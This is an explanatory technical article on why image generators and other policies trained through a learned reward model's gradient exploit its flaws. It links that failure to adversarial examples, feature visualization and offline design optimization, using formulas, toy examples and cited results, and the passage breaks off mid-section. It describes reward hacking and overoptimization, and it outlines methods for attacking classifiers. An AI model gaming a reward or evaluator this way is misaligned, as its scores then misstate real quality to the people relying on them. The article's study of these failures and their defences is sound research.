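# Reward model gradients and adversarial examples: why policies trained by backpropagation through a learned evaluator find flawed high scores

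## What does it mean to train a policy on a reward model's gradient?

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a model that produces outputs or actions, and it is trained to increase its reward, a number that rates each one. Sometimes a program can compute the reward, as with the points in a video game. But nobody knows how to write a program that determines whether a picture is attractive or fits its caption, and asking people to rate every picture takes too long. Developers therefore train a second neural network, called a learned evaluator, to predict people's ratings, and train the policy to maximize the prediction. A learned evaluator is called a reward model if it scores finished outputs, and a critic if it scores single actions by the reward they are likely to bring later.

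Because the evaluator is a neural network, its score has a derivative with respect to the picture or action it scores, and training can use that derivative to adjust the policy toward higher scores. Scores then rise quickly, but the pictures often start to look wrong to people. Since at least 2013, researchers have deliberately used the same kind of derivative to make inputs that fool image classifiers.

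### Learning a score from comparisons

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, built what they call the first general-purpose reward model for text-to-image generation. Trained annotators worked for two months to produce valid rankings of images for this model, covering 8,878 prompts. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, call it impractical to collect human feedback while a generator trains.

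The training data are comparisons. For each prompt the annotators ranked between four and nine images, and the rankings yielded 136,892 compared pairs. The network f takes a prompt T and an image x and gives a single number. Training minimizes this loss, averaged over the pairs:

−log σ( f(T, better image) − f(T, worse image) ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The value of σ is the predicted probability that a person prefers the better image. If the two images score equally, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the better image scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The loss also has no term for images that nobody ranked, so the score of an image unlike any in the dataset is whatever the network extrapolates.

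On held-out comparisons, the finished model picked the preferred image 65.1% of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (65.3%). So the proxy score (the evaluator's output) seems a decent stand-in for the true objective (the quality it estimates), at least on images like those the annotators saw.

A critic learns from observed rewards instead of comparisons. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) denotes it as a function Q(s, a) that predicts the return, the sum of rewards until the end of the episode, after action a in state s. Training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted and observed returns. If there are five possible actions, a program can compute Q for all five and choose the action with the highest value. If the action is continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint, the program cannot check every possible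 action, so a policy network proposes one and learns by following the gradient of Q uphill. In a task with only one step, the critic predicts the immediate reward, so it is nearly the same as a reward model.

### Reward hacking

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use "reward hacking" for cases where optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Their formal definition applies to a pair of reward functions, a proxy and a true reward. The pair is hackable relative to a set of policies if one policy in the set earns more proxy reward but less true reward than another.

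Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic then earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning just the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. A robot that switches from those two rooms to the attic raises its proxy reward and lowers its true reward. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, even though the proxy still leaves out the kitchen.

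That second case offers limited reassurance because it depends on the robot having only a few fixed cleaning plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant. By this standard, practically every learned evaluator is hackable. The theorem doesn't establish whether an optimizer will reach the bad policy, or after how many steps, which is what matters in practice.

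Work on image generators uses the term "reward hacking" more loosely. Kim and Sim apply it whenever the proxy score rises without a matching improvement in perceptual quality, even if quality stays flat. Often the proxy score and the true objective both rise at first, and then the true objective falls while the proxy score keeps rising. This second phase is overoptimization. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes hacks that exploit a flawed reward signal from hacks that exploit flaws in the environment, such as bugs in a simulator. A generator that exploits its reward model is an example of the first kind.

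### Two ways to climb a score

The policy network, or generator, turns random noise z into an output x = g(z; θ), where θ is the network's weights. The evaluator gives x a score r(x), and training should raise the average score over the noise. The task is to estimate how that average changes with θ. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca et al., 2019) surveys the available estimators, two of which matter here.

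The pathwise estimator applies the chain rule to one sampled output:

∂r/∂θ = Jᵀ · ∂r/∂x, where J = ∂x/∂θ

The factor ∂r/∂x is the input gradient. It has one entry for each number in the output, such as each colour value of each pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes as that number increases, with the evaluator's weights fixed. The matrix J contains the derivative of every output number with respect to every weight of the generator. Multiplying the input gradient by the transpose of J converts a direction for the output into a direction for the weights. Backpropagation computes this product without storing J. Pathwise training means updating a policy with this product.

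Pathwise training requires the score to be a continuous function of the policy's weights for every value of the noise, as *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) explains. Pixel values meet this condition, but words don't, because a language model's output jumps from one word to another. This is a large part of why most of the evidence on pathwise training comes from images and continuous control.

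Sampling-based training makes no use of the input gradient. Its basic estimator, REINFORCE, multiplies the score by the gradient of the output's log-probability:

r(x) · ∂ log p(x; θ)/∂θ

An output with a high score becomes more probable, and one with a negative score less so. PPO and GRPO, both common in the training of language models, are refinements of this idea. The evaluator can be a black box, and the output can be discrete. The price, as *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes, is that the estimate can have high variance. (Statisticians call the gradient of the log-probability the "score function", an unlucky name here, as it has nothing to do with the evaluator's score.)

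A toy case shows both at work. Take an output of two numbers and a generator with two weights, a and b, both currently zero:

x₁ = a + z₁ and x₂ = a + b + z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal noise. Let the evaluator's score be r(x) = x₁ + 3x₂. The input gradient is then (1, 3) everywhere. Weight a moves both outputs and weight b only the second, so multiplying by Jᵀ gives (1 + 3, 3) = (4, 3). Every sample gives this same answer, because the score is linear; with a curved score the pathwise estimates would scatter too.

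The sampling-based update multiplies an output's score by the gradient of its log-probability, which for this generator is Jᵀz, or (z₁ + z₂, z₂). Suppose the first draw of noise is (1, −0.5). The output is (1, −0.5), its score is −0.5, and the log-probability gradient is (0.5, −0.5). The update is therefore (−0.25, 0.25), which lowers a, although raising a raises the score. A second draw of (0.5, 1) has a score of 3.5 and gives an update of (5.25, 3.5). The average of the two updates is (2.5, 1.875), which points exactly along (4, 3), but only because these two draws are perpendicular and equally long, which random draws rarely are. The single-draw estimate for a has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 6, so reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value takes about 225 samples, whereas the pathwise update needed one.

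Both updates here multiply a vector by Jᵀ. For pathwise training that vector is the input gradient, and for sampling-based training it is the noise times the score. Averaged over many samples, the two updates converge to the same gradient, because both are unbiased estimates of it. Suppose people care only about x₁, and the coefficient of 3 on x₂ is the evaluator's mistake. Both methods then train the policy to exploit that mistake, and on average they move it in the same direction. In this example, the methods differ in how many samples they need to find that direction.

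### Sending the gradient through a diffusion model

Much of the evidence on pathwise training comes from diffusion models, the networks behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion. To train one, developers add random noise to real images and teach a network to predict that noise. To make a picture, a program starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise in it, removes part of that estimate, and repeats, typically 40 or 50 times. A text prompt steers each step. The popular DDIM sampler adds no noise after the start, so the whole process is one differentiable function from starting noise to finished image. This function is the g in the chain rule's x = g(z; θ), and computing J means differentiating through dozens of applications of the same network.

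Xu and colleagues point out that diffusion models give no likelihood for a finished image, so sampling-based methods have to work around this. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, describe the usual remedy, which treats each denoising step as an action with a known Gaussian probability. They also subtract a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference policy, here the original model.

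The difficulty for pathwise methods is instead the length of the chain. The three best-known methods differ mainly in how much of the chain they differentiate.

ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, differentiates a single denoising step. It runs the denoising without recording gradients up to a random point among the last ten of 40 steps, then jumps from there to a prediction of the clean image. It scores that prediction and backpropagates through the jump. The point has to come late because the reward model's scores don't distinguish good images from bad ones in earlier predictions. To slow overfitting, Xu and colleagues mix in the original denoising loss on real images.

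*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduces DRaFT, which scores the finished image. The basic version backpropagates through all 50 denoising steps. To fit this into memory, Clark and colleagues freeze the original weights and train small matrices added to them (low-rank adapters, or LoRA), and they recompute intermediate results instead of storing them. DRaFT-K backpropagates through only the last K steps. DRaFT-LV backpropagates through only the last step, but it adds fresh noise to the finished image several times and combines the gradients to lower their variance. Gradients exploded as K grew, and backpropagating through one step gave the best reward for the computation used. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, had found training on the last step alone very unstable.

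*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes AlignProp, which also scores the finished image and backpropagates through a random number of steps between 0 and 50. Backpropagating through the full chain had caused the model to produce the same image for every prompt within two training epochs. A fixed cut-off would favour the last steps, which mostly set fine detail, over the early ones, which determine what the picture shows.

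Cutting the chain short generally makes the gradient a biased estimate of the full one, so the agreement with sampling-based training in the toy example may not hold exactly for DRaFT-K or ReFL.

### Adversarial examples and feature visualization

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started with an image that a classifier labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. In practice, they kept the classifier's weights fixed and minimized the size of the change plus the classifier's loss on the wrong label. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a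 standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still labelled about half of them correctly. Such errors are therefore common, but random search near an image rarely finds them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) added to the definition that the change is small and deliberately worst-case.

Feature visualization shows what a unit inside a network responds to, starting from random noise instead of a natural image. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes changing the noise along the derivative of the unit's activation until the activation is high. Without further constraints, the result is mostly noise and high-frequency patterns, which the article links closely to adversarial examples. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports images made by this kind of ascent that a classifier assigned to a class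 with 99.99% confidence, though most were unrecognizable. Images that resemble the realistic ones the network was trained on are called on-manifold, and these are off-manifold. Producing recognizable pictures requires a constraint, such as a penalty on high frequencies or a generator that supplies natural-looking images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) reports that the unwanted patterns are also rarer in networks trained to resist adversarial examples.

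Clark and colleagues used a diffusion model for the same purpose, running DRaFT with an image classifier as the reward model. They rewarded pictures made from the prompt "mouse" when the classifier labelled them "cat". The generated mice mostly kept their shape but took on cat-like textures. Clark and colleagues meant to fool the classifier, but Kim and Sim argue that ordinary reward fine-tuning does much the same by accident, and describe reward hacking in diffusion models as a form of adversarial attack.

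The likeness to adversarial examples might explain how fast these policies hack their reward, which flaws they exploit, both, or neither. It might explain the speed because the input gradient has an entry for every pixel, while a sampled score is one number for the whole picture, so a policy trained with the gradient might reach the evaluator's errors after far fewer updates. It might explain which flaws they exploit if the gradient leads to the high-frequency patterns and stray textures of adversarial examples, which a policy trained on sampled scores would seldom meet. The toy example gives some support to the first explanation and none to the second, but it has only two output numbers and a linear score, whereas an image generator has many outputs and a nonlinear score.

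## Is this the same computation as making an adversarial example?

Making an adversarial example and training a generator on its reward model are partly the same computation. Both begin by backpropagating a network's output to its input. An attacker then changes the pixels along that gradient. A training step instead changes the generator's weights, which changes the pixels, usually in a somewhat different direction. The difference between the two directions depends on the generator and has a simple formula.

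### Four ways to use an input gradient

Projected gradient descent is a widely used attack on image classifiers. It starts from a natural image and a limit on the change, such as 0.01 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. It repeatedly changes the image to make the classifier more wrong, and whenever a step exceeds the limit, it moves the image back to the nearest one within the limit. *Optimization by Directional Attacks* (Bouchet and Vidal, 2025) describes an attack within this 0.01 limit on the classifier ResNet18, which had recognized a photograph of a Samoyed dog with 88% confidence. After the attack, the photograph looked the same, but ResNet18 labelled it a crane with nearly 100% confidence.

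Offline design optimization uses the gradient to look for useful designs. Engineers have records of past designs and their performance, but testing new designs during the search is too expensive or dangerous. They fit a neural network to the records and follow its input gradient to a design with higher predicted performance. The network is a learned evaluator, and the design is its input.

| | What varies | What it maximizes | Starting point | Constraint | One input or many |
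|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient attack | Pixels | The classifier's loss, or its confidence in a chosen wrong label | A natural image | A small limit on the total change | One |
| Feature visualization | Pixels | The activation of a unit or output | Random noise | None, or a penalty on unnatural patterns | One |
| Offline design optimization | The numbers that describe a design | Predicted performance | The best designs on record | Often only the number of steps | One at a time |
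| Pathwise training | The generator's weights | The reward model's average score | A pretrained generator | What the generator can produce, sometimes with a penalty for drifting | Many: all noise draws and prompts |

The limit on an attack keeps the change small enough that the correct label stays the same. A photo of a Samoyed with slightly altered pixels still shows a Samoyed, so if the classifier's label changes, the classifier must be wrong. The other three procedures can move far from where they started, so a higher score at the end may be an error or a real improvement.

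Apart from the limit, attacks and design optimization are similar enough that the same software can do both. Bouchet and Vidal use off-the-shelf attack code to optimize the output of a trained network that replaces a slow simulation. At each design, the code searches within a given radius for a change that pushes the network's output in the desired direction. If the problem has no constraints, one valid attack is a step along the input gradient, rescaled to that radius, which is ordinary gradient ascent. After a successful step, the search continues from the new design, so a series of small attacks can move the design any distance.

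In Bouchet and Vidal's experiments, the attack step was unreliable on its own, but combined with a derivative-free search it was faster than the derivative-free baselines. They count a high output from the network as success, but an engineer would also have to check that the physical system matches the network's output.

### What a weight step does to the picture

Write u for the input gradient ∂r/∂x. Plain gradient ascent with step size η changes the output by

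Δx = ηu

Pathwise training instead changes the weights, with J = ∂x/∂θ as before:

Δθ = η Jᵀu

A small change of weights moves the output by approximately J times that change, so

Δx ≈ J Δθ = η J Jᵀu

The two updates differ by the factor J Jᵀ, a matrix with one row and one column for each output pixel. Its entry in row i and column j is large if the weights that move pixel j also move pixel i. If J Jᵀ is the identity matrix, pathwise training and plain ascent are the same. The simplest example is a generator whose weights are the pixels themselves, so that x = θ. Training it from random noise is feature visualization, and training it from a photograph with a limit on the change is an adversarial attack.

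For any other generator, J Jᵀ acts as a filter on the input gradient. It amplifies changes that the weights produce easily, damps those they produce with difficulty, and removes those they cannot produce at all. It can't turn the climb around, because the score changes by approximately

uᵀΔx = η uᵀJ Jᵀu = η |Jᵀu|²

and a squared length is never negative.

The toy generator from before, with x₁ = a + z₁ and x₂ = a + b + z₂, has derivatives with respect to (a, b) of (1, 0) for the first output and (1, 1) for the second, so its filter J Jᵀ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). The score was x₁ + 3x₂, which gives u = (1, 3). Plain ascent moves the output along u, while pathwise training moves it along J Jᵀu = (4, 7). If people care only about x₁ and the 3x₂ term is an error in the evaluator, plain ascent adds three units of useless x₂ for every unit of x₁, and pathwise training adds 1.75.

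That improvement depends on how the weights happen to connect to the outputs. If the generator were instead x₁ = a + z₁ and x₂ = 10b + z₂, the filter would multiply the second entry of the gradient by 100, and pathwise training would add 300 units of x₂ for every unit of x₁. A filter can therefore suppress an evaluator's error or magnify it. A pretrained image generator may well move more easily toward other realistic pictures than toward static, which would help suppress such errors.

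Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert tested a filter of this kind in *Feature Visualization*. They described each image by the strength of its spatial frequencies instead of by its pixels, and scaled the frequencies to have equal energy. (In the notation above, the frequency strengths are the weights, and J converts them to pixels.) The images looked much better and developed faster. Even without other constraints, the filter seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. High frequencies increased when they instead chose the steepest direction for a given maximum change per pixel, which is how the Samoyed attack measured change.

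Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert point out that such a filter changes the direction and speed of the climb but does not move the maxima. If J Jᵀ is invertible, J Jᵀu is zero only where u is zero, so the filtered climb can stop only where the plain one can. It may still reach a different one of those points, and they could not tell whether their filter did that or merely saved time. For a reward model, this means that damping a flaw delays its exploitation, so the length of training matters a great deal. Only a generator that cannot produce the flawed pattern rules out exploitation.

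The formula is exact only in the limit of small steps, and two common practices change it. Optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient separately, which adds a matrix P and gives η J P Jᵀu. Truncated methods such as DRaFT-K compute Jᵀ through only the last few denoising steps, but the same weights act at every step, so the update still changes the picture through the full J. With truncation, the change in score is no longer proportional to a squared length, so an update can lower the score.

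### Every other picture moves too

An attack on one photograph leaves all other photographs alone. A weight step made for one noise draw z also changes the picture that the generator makes from another draw z′. If J′ is the matrix of derivatives at z′, that second picture changes by

Δx′ ≈ η J′Jᵀu

and its score changes by η (J′ᵀu′)·(Jᵀu), where u′ is its own input gradient. The score of the second picture rises if the two pictures call for similar weight changes, and falls if they call for opposite ones. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, use a dot product of the same form, the neural tangent kernel, to analyse how training an evaluator on one input changes its prediction for another.

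At one extreme, J′Jᵀ is zero for every pair of different draws. Each picture then has its own weights, and training amounts to many separate ascents. At the other extreme, the generator adds one learned pattern to every noise image, x = θ + z. J is then the identity for every draw, so each step changes all pictures in the same way. This is nearly the procedure for making a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes a classifier misclassify most images it is added to. The main difference is that the pattern's size has no limit here.

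Sharing weights affects which errors training exploits. Suppose each picture's input gradient has a part of length 1 that is the same for all pictures and a part of length 3 that points in a random direction for each. An attack on one picture gets nine tenths of its gain from the individual part, because each part's gain is proportional to the square of its length. If the one-pattern generator averages the gradients of 100 pictures, the shared part still has length 1, but the individual parts mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 0.3. On a picture outside the batch, nearly all the expected gain comes from the shared part.

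Real generators fall in between, since they respond to the noise and the prompt and can change different pictures in different ways. Still, pathwise training probably favours flaws that raise the score of almost any picture, such as a texture or colour that the reward model overrates everywhere. Once the generator's weights encode such a flaw, it may also appear for prompts that weren't used in training.

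### What ascent finds without a filter

If J Jᵀ is the identity, each step moves the image along the input gradient itself. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got high-frequency patterns when they optimized images this way, even when they tuned the step size carefully or ran the optimization for longer, though longer runs also brought out some of what the unit really detects.

They do not fully understand where the patterns come from, but they trace an important part of the cause to layers that reduce an image's resolution by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring values. Backpropagation through these layers gives some pixels systematically larger gradients than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern. This affects which flaws a policy exploits, because an optimizer that follows the input gradient receives the checkerboard directly, unlike one that uses only scores.

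Small random transformations suppress much of this noise. Before each step, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5% and rotated it by up to 5 degrees. A pattern that works only when exactly aligned with the network's layers then gains little. Averaging over many pictures during pathwise training might similarly remove such patterns, but only if the patterns differ from picture to picture.

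Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune made most of the images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* with an evolutionary algorithm rather than a gradient, which makes the images a useful comparison. The algorithm alters images at random and keeps an altered image if a classifier assigns it to some class with more confidence than it did any earlier image. In under 50 generations, this produced unrecognizable images that a small network for handwritten digits classified with at least 99.99% confidence.

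AlexNet, a larger network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. When the algorithm altered individual pixels, the median confidence over all classes was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached at least 99%. The three researchers then evolved small networks that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetric and repetitive images. The median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs. People shown these images without the label would not name the class, though many of the images contained a recognisable feature of it, such as a baseball's red stitching on white.

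So restricting the search to more regular images made the classifier easier to fool. These image-drawing networks play the same role as a generator in pathwise training because they determine which images a small change can reach. Excluding static from the search does not necessarily exclude the evaluator's errors, and it may lead the search to more of them.

Gradient ascent, starting from the average training image plus a little noise, produced a third kind of image that looked different from both evolved kinds. The classifier was the same each time, so the search method affects which of its errors are found. But the evolved images show that an optimizer can find confident errors without the input gradient.

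Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune favour the explanation that a classifier only has to separate its training classes from one another. It divides the whole space of possible images among the classes, including vast regions that contain no training images. An image deep inside one of these regions can get a very confident label. A reward model has much the same problem with images that nobody ranked.

Different networks make some of the same errors. A second AlexNet, trained from different initial weights, gave the same top label to 64% of the images evolved for the first. Only 6% got more than 99% confidence from both. About a fifth of the images kept their label between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture. Averaging the confidence of three architectures did not prevent fooling, as the evolved images still reached a median confidence of 65.2%.

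Retraining on the fooling images, with a new class for them, made no difference on the digits even after 15 rounds, but one round on the photographs cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suspect that the photographs were easier because the evolved images differ more obviously from photographs than from digits. If they are right, the flawed images that are hardest to train a reward model to reject would be those that look most like good pictures.

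### The same failure in design optimization

Fooling images look wrong to anyone, but they have no measured quality to compare with the network's confidence. In design optimization, researchers can measure a design's quality after the ascent by testing it in a simulator or another stand-in for reality.

Trabucco and colleagues used seven tasks from the Design-Bench collection. For each task, they fitted a network to a fixed set of past designs and took gradient steps from designs in that set. The set had 21,263 designs for the superconductor task, 25,009 for each of the two robot bodies and 3,200 for the hopping robot's controller. Each method proposed 128 designs. The table gives the true values for plain gradient ascent on an ordinary fitted network, averaged over eight trials, on the paper's scale for each task.

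| Task | What a design consists of | Best past design | Best of 128 after ascent | Median of 128 after ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 86 numbers | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.476 |
| Ant robot's body | 60 numbers | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.134 |
| D'Kitty robot's body | 56 numbers | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.509 |
| Hopping robot's controller | 5,126 network weights | 1.0 | 1.035 | 0.092 |
| Fluorescent protein | A protein sequence | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.838 |
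| DNA binding | 8 DNA letters | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.609 |
| Ribosome loading | 50 DNA letters | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.593 |

Plain ascent did badly on the three robot tasks and quite well on most of the others. For the controller, the best of the 128 designs slightly beat the best past design, but the median design was nearly worthless. The median matters more to a generator's users, because they see typical outputs rather than the best of 128.

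These are true values, given without the network's predictions, but they still imply a lower bound on the gap between the two. Each sufficiently small ascent step raises the prediction, so if the network fitted the best past ant design at about 0.565, it predicted a higher value for that design after the ascent. The ascent normally starts from the highest-scoring past designs, and the best of the 128 results had a true value of only 0.293. The network would therefore have overestimated the design that began as the best by at least 0.27, about half its original value.

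The true value under plain gradient ascent reaches a good level, then soon declines as the steps continue. This is overoptimization, and it happens here without a generator or reinforcement learning. Stopping in time would keep the gain, but in this setting nobody can measure the true value during the search.

In *RoMA*, Yu, Ahn and colleagues (2021) attribute the failure to adversarial examples. They argue that because neural networks are not smooth, the ascent easily finds inputs where the prediction diverges from the truth. They compared methods on six Design-Bench tasks with 128 proposals each, and their results for plain ascent differ from those above. The median ant had a true value of 318.0, compared with 108.5 for the best past design, and the median D'Kitty also beat its past best. The median controller again did much worse, scoring 185.0 against a past best of 1,361.6, and this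 time the median protein and superconductor also fell short.

The two papers used different versions of the data. Yu and colleagues had 12,300 past ant designs and 9,546 past D'Kitty designs, far fewer than Trabucco and colleagues. The designs in these smaller datasets may also have been poorer, leaving more room for real improvement, but the scales differ too much to check. Whether plain ascent ends below its starting point seems to depend on the data as much as on the method.

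Some of the "true" values may also be unreliable. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these values sometimes come from a simulator and sometimes from another trained network. In the seven-task comparison, trained models scored the superconductors, the proteins and the ribosome loading, and the median after ascent did not fall below the best past design on any of these. A trained model used for scoring might share the errors that the ascent exploited in the original network, just as separately trained classifiers can be fooled by the same images. The six-task figures don't fit this pattern, so shared error is only a suspicion.

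Both groups propose a repair, based on different views of the failure. Trabucco and colleagues call the likeness to adversarial examples superficial. They write that the usual defence, making the network smoother, may not help if the true function isn't smooth. Their method instead trains the network to give lower predictions for designs that an optimizer would reach. During training it runs 50 ascent steps from past designs, then adds a penalty that lowers the predictions for the resulting designs and raises those for the past designs. The final search also takes 50 steps, so that it stays among designs whose predictions have been lowered in this way.

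Their method raised the median score from 0.134 to 0.519 for the ant, from 0.509 to 0.885 for D'Kitty and from 0.092 to 0.375 for the controller. On superconductors it lowered the median from 0.476 to 0.386, presumably because pessimism also discouraged real improvements.

RoMA smooths the network in two stages. It first trains the network with noise added to the designs and with the weights perturbed in the most harmful way within a small range. Then, before each ascent step, it adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the input gradient at the current design without changing the prediction much. The median controller's score rose from 185.0 with plain ascent to 560.1 with RoMA. Yu and colleagues took the plain ascent figures from earlier work, so the comparison isn't entirely clean, but removing parts of RoMA on the controller task showed that both stages helped.

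Comparing smoothing with pessimism does not clearly favor either explanation. If non-smoothness were the whole problem, smoothing should beat pessimism by a wide margin, but it did so only on the ant task, where the best of 128 designs scored 468.5 for RoMA, the smoothing method, and 378.8 for the pessimistic model. The two methods were within about one standard deviation of each other on the controller and molecule tasks, and the pessimistic model had a small lead on superconductors.

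The comparison by Trabucco and colleagues also includes REINFORCE, a sampling-based method that likewise learned only from the past designs. Its median ant had a value of 0.138, almost as poor as the 0.134 from gradient ascent, and its median D'Kitty and controller were worse than those from gradient ascent. So in these tasks, an optimizer could end up with bad designs without using the input gradient. Gradient ascent may still have reached them sooner, since the final values don't show how many steps each method took.

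## Why does the number of output dimensions matter?

An action for a robot arm with seven joints consists of seven numbers, while a 512 × 512 colour image contains 786,432. Many image generators work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels. A typical latent has 64 × 64 positions with four numbers each, or 16,384 in all. The gradient of an evaluator's score with respect to its input has one entry for each input number, so it carries far more information about an image than about an arm movement.

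*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned in 2016 that a policy may be able to hack a learned reward function that has "pathologically high values along at least one dimension". With more dimensions, it is more likely that at least one has this flaw. In Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's explanation of adversarial examples, tiny errors across many dimensions can add up to a large one, even if no single dimension is badly wrong.

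### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An 8-bit image records each colour value in steps of 1/255 of the full range, so a sensible classifier should ignore any change smaller than that. But if an attacker changes every pixel by a tiny amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, every change raises the score. With d pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by εmd, although each pixel changes by only ε.

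How fast this gain grows with d depends on what happens to m. Suppose the gradient has a Euclidean length of 1 whatever the dimension, and all its entries are equally large. Each entry must then be 1/√d in size, so that the squares add up to 1, and the gain is

d × ε × 1/√d = ε√d

If an attacker picks the signs at random, the result is a sum of d terms, each either +ε/√d or −ε/√d. This sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ε for any d.

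| Output | Dimensions | Gain from following the gradient's signs | Typical size of the change from random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action of a seven-joint arm | 7 | 2.6ε | ε |
| 64 × 64 × 4 image latent | 16,384 | 128ε | ε |
| 512 × 512 colour image | 786,432 | 887ε | ε |

The gains in the third column are upper limits. The gain is smaller if the gradient has a few large entries and many small ones, and it is only ε if all but one of the entries are zero. A training step doesn't cap the change to each pixel, but limiting the step's total length instead gives the same ratio for any gradient. A step of length L along the gradient raises the score by L, while a random step of that length typically changes it by about L/√d.

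Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea with a single-step attack that changes each pixel by ε according to the sign of the gradient. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, a simple linear classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the attacked images and a deeper network mislabelled 89.4%. Training the deeper kind of network on digits with random changes of ±ε left its error rate on attacked digits at 86.2%, while training a larger version on attacked digits reduced the rate to 17.9%. Training on random noise helps less because the noise has an expected effect of zero on a linear score.

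With a reward model, high dimension speeds up whatever the gradient leads to, including real improvements.

### Finding the direction from scores alone

An optimizer without the input gradient has to estimate the direction from scores, and this gets harder as d grows. Suppose it tries n random changes v₁, …, vₙ to one output, each with independent standard normal entries, and records how much each one changes the score. If the score is linear with a gradient u of length 1, change vᵢ alters it by u·vᵢ. A simple estimate of u multiplies each random change by its effect on the score and takes the average:

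û = (1/n) Σ (u·vᵢ) vᵢ

Along u itself, this is an average of squared standard normal numbers, which comes to about 1. In each of the d − 1 perpendicular directions, it is an average of n products of two independent standard normal numbers, which has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/n. The error therefore has a squared length of about (d − 1)/n, and the cosine of the angle between û and u is about

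1/√(1 + (d − 1)/n) ≈ √(n/(n + d))

The cosine is also the score gain from a step along û divided by the gain from an equally long step along u. With 100 random changes, this ratio is 0.97 for the robot arm, 0.08 for the latent and 0.01 for the full image. Reaching 0.9 takes roughly 30 changes for the arm, 70,000 for the latent and 3.4 million for the image. Backpropagation computes u exactly with a small multiple of the computation needed for one score, whatever the dimension.

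A better estimator helps somewhat, but the number of samples still has to grow in proportion to the dimension. If the score is linear and free of noise, d random changes give d equations, which determine u. With n changes, where n is less than d, the best estimate has a cosine of about √(n/d) with u.

These figures would greatly overstate how many samples REINFORCE, PPO or GRPO needs to train an image generator, because those methods estimate how to change the weights, not the pixels. For example, a generator might have one trainable weight that sets the brightness of the whole picture. If only the brightness varies from sample to sample, a handful of samples would be enough to tell whether brighter pictures score higher, even though each picture has 786,432 colour values. More generally, if the weights control k fixed patterns and the samples differ only in those patterns, k replaces d in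 the formula.

The samples must differ only in those patterns. If the policy adds independent noise to every pixel, most of the variation in the score comes from changes the weights cannot produce, which makes the effect of the weights harder to detect. The cosine is then about √(ns/(ns + k)), where s is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the k patterns. For randomly chosen patterns, s is about k/d, so the formula is again √(n/(n + d)), as if training had to learn about every pixel separately.

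A pretrained diffusion model is probably closer to the favourable case. Two of its pictures for the same prompt tend to differ more in layout, lighting and pose than in independent pixel noise, so comparing their scores mostly gives information about those properties. Sampling-based training should therefore be much faster than one would expect from the pixel count, but slow to discover flaws that look like static, since the samples hardly vary in that way. Finding out how large the gap is in practice requires measuring training speeds.

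### Does the square root hold for deep networks?

Goodfellow and colleagues kept the average weight m fixed, which makes the gain grow in proportion to d. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues correct this growth to √d. Developers normally choose a network's starting weights at random, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so that signals keep the same strength from layer to layer. A typical first-layer weight therefore shrinks as inputs are added.

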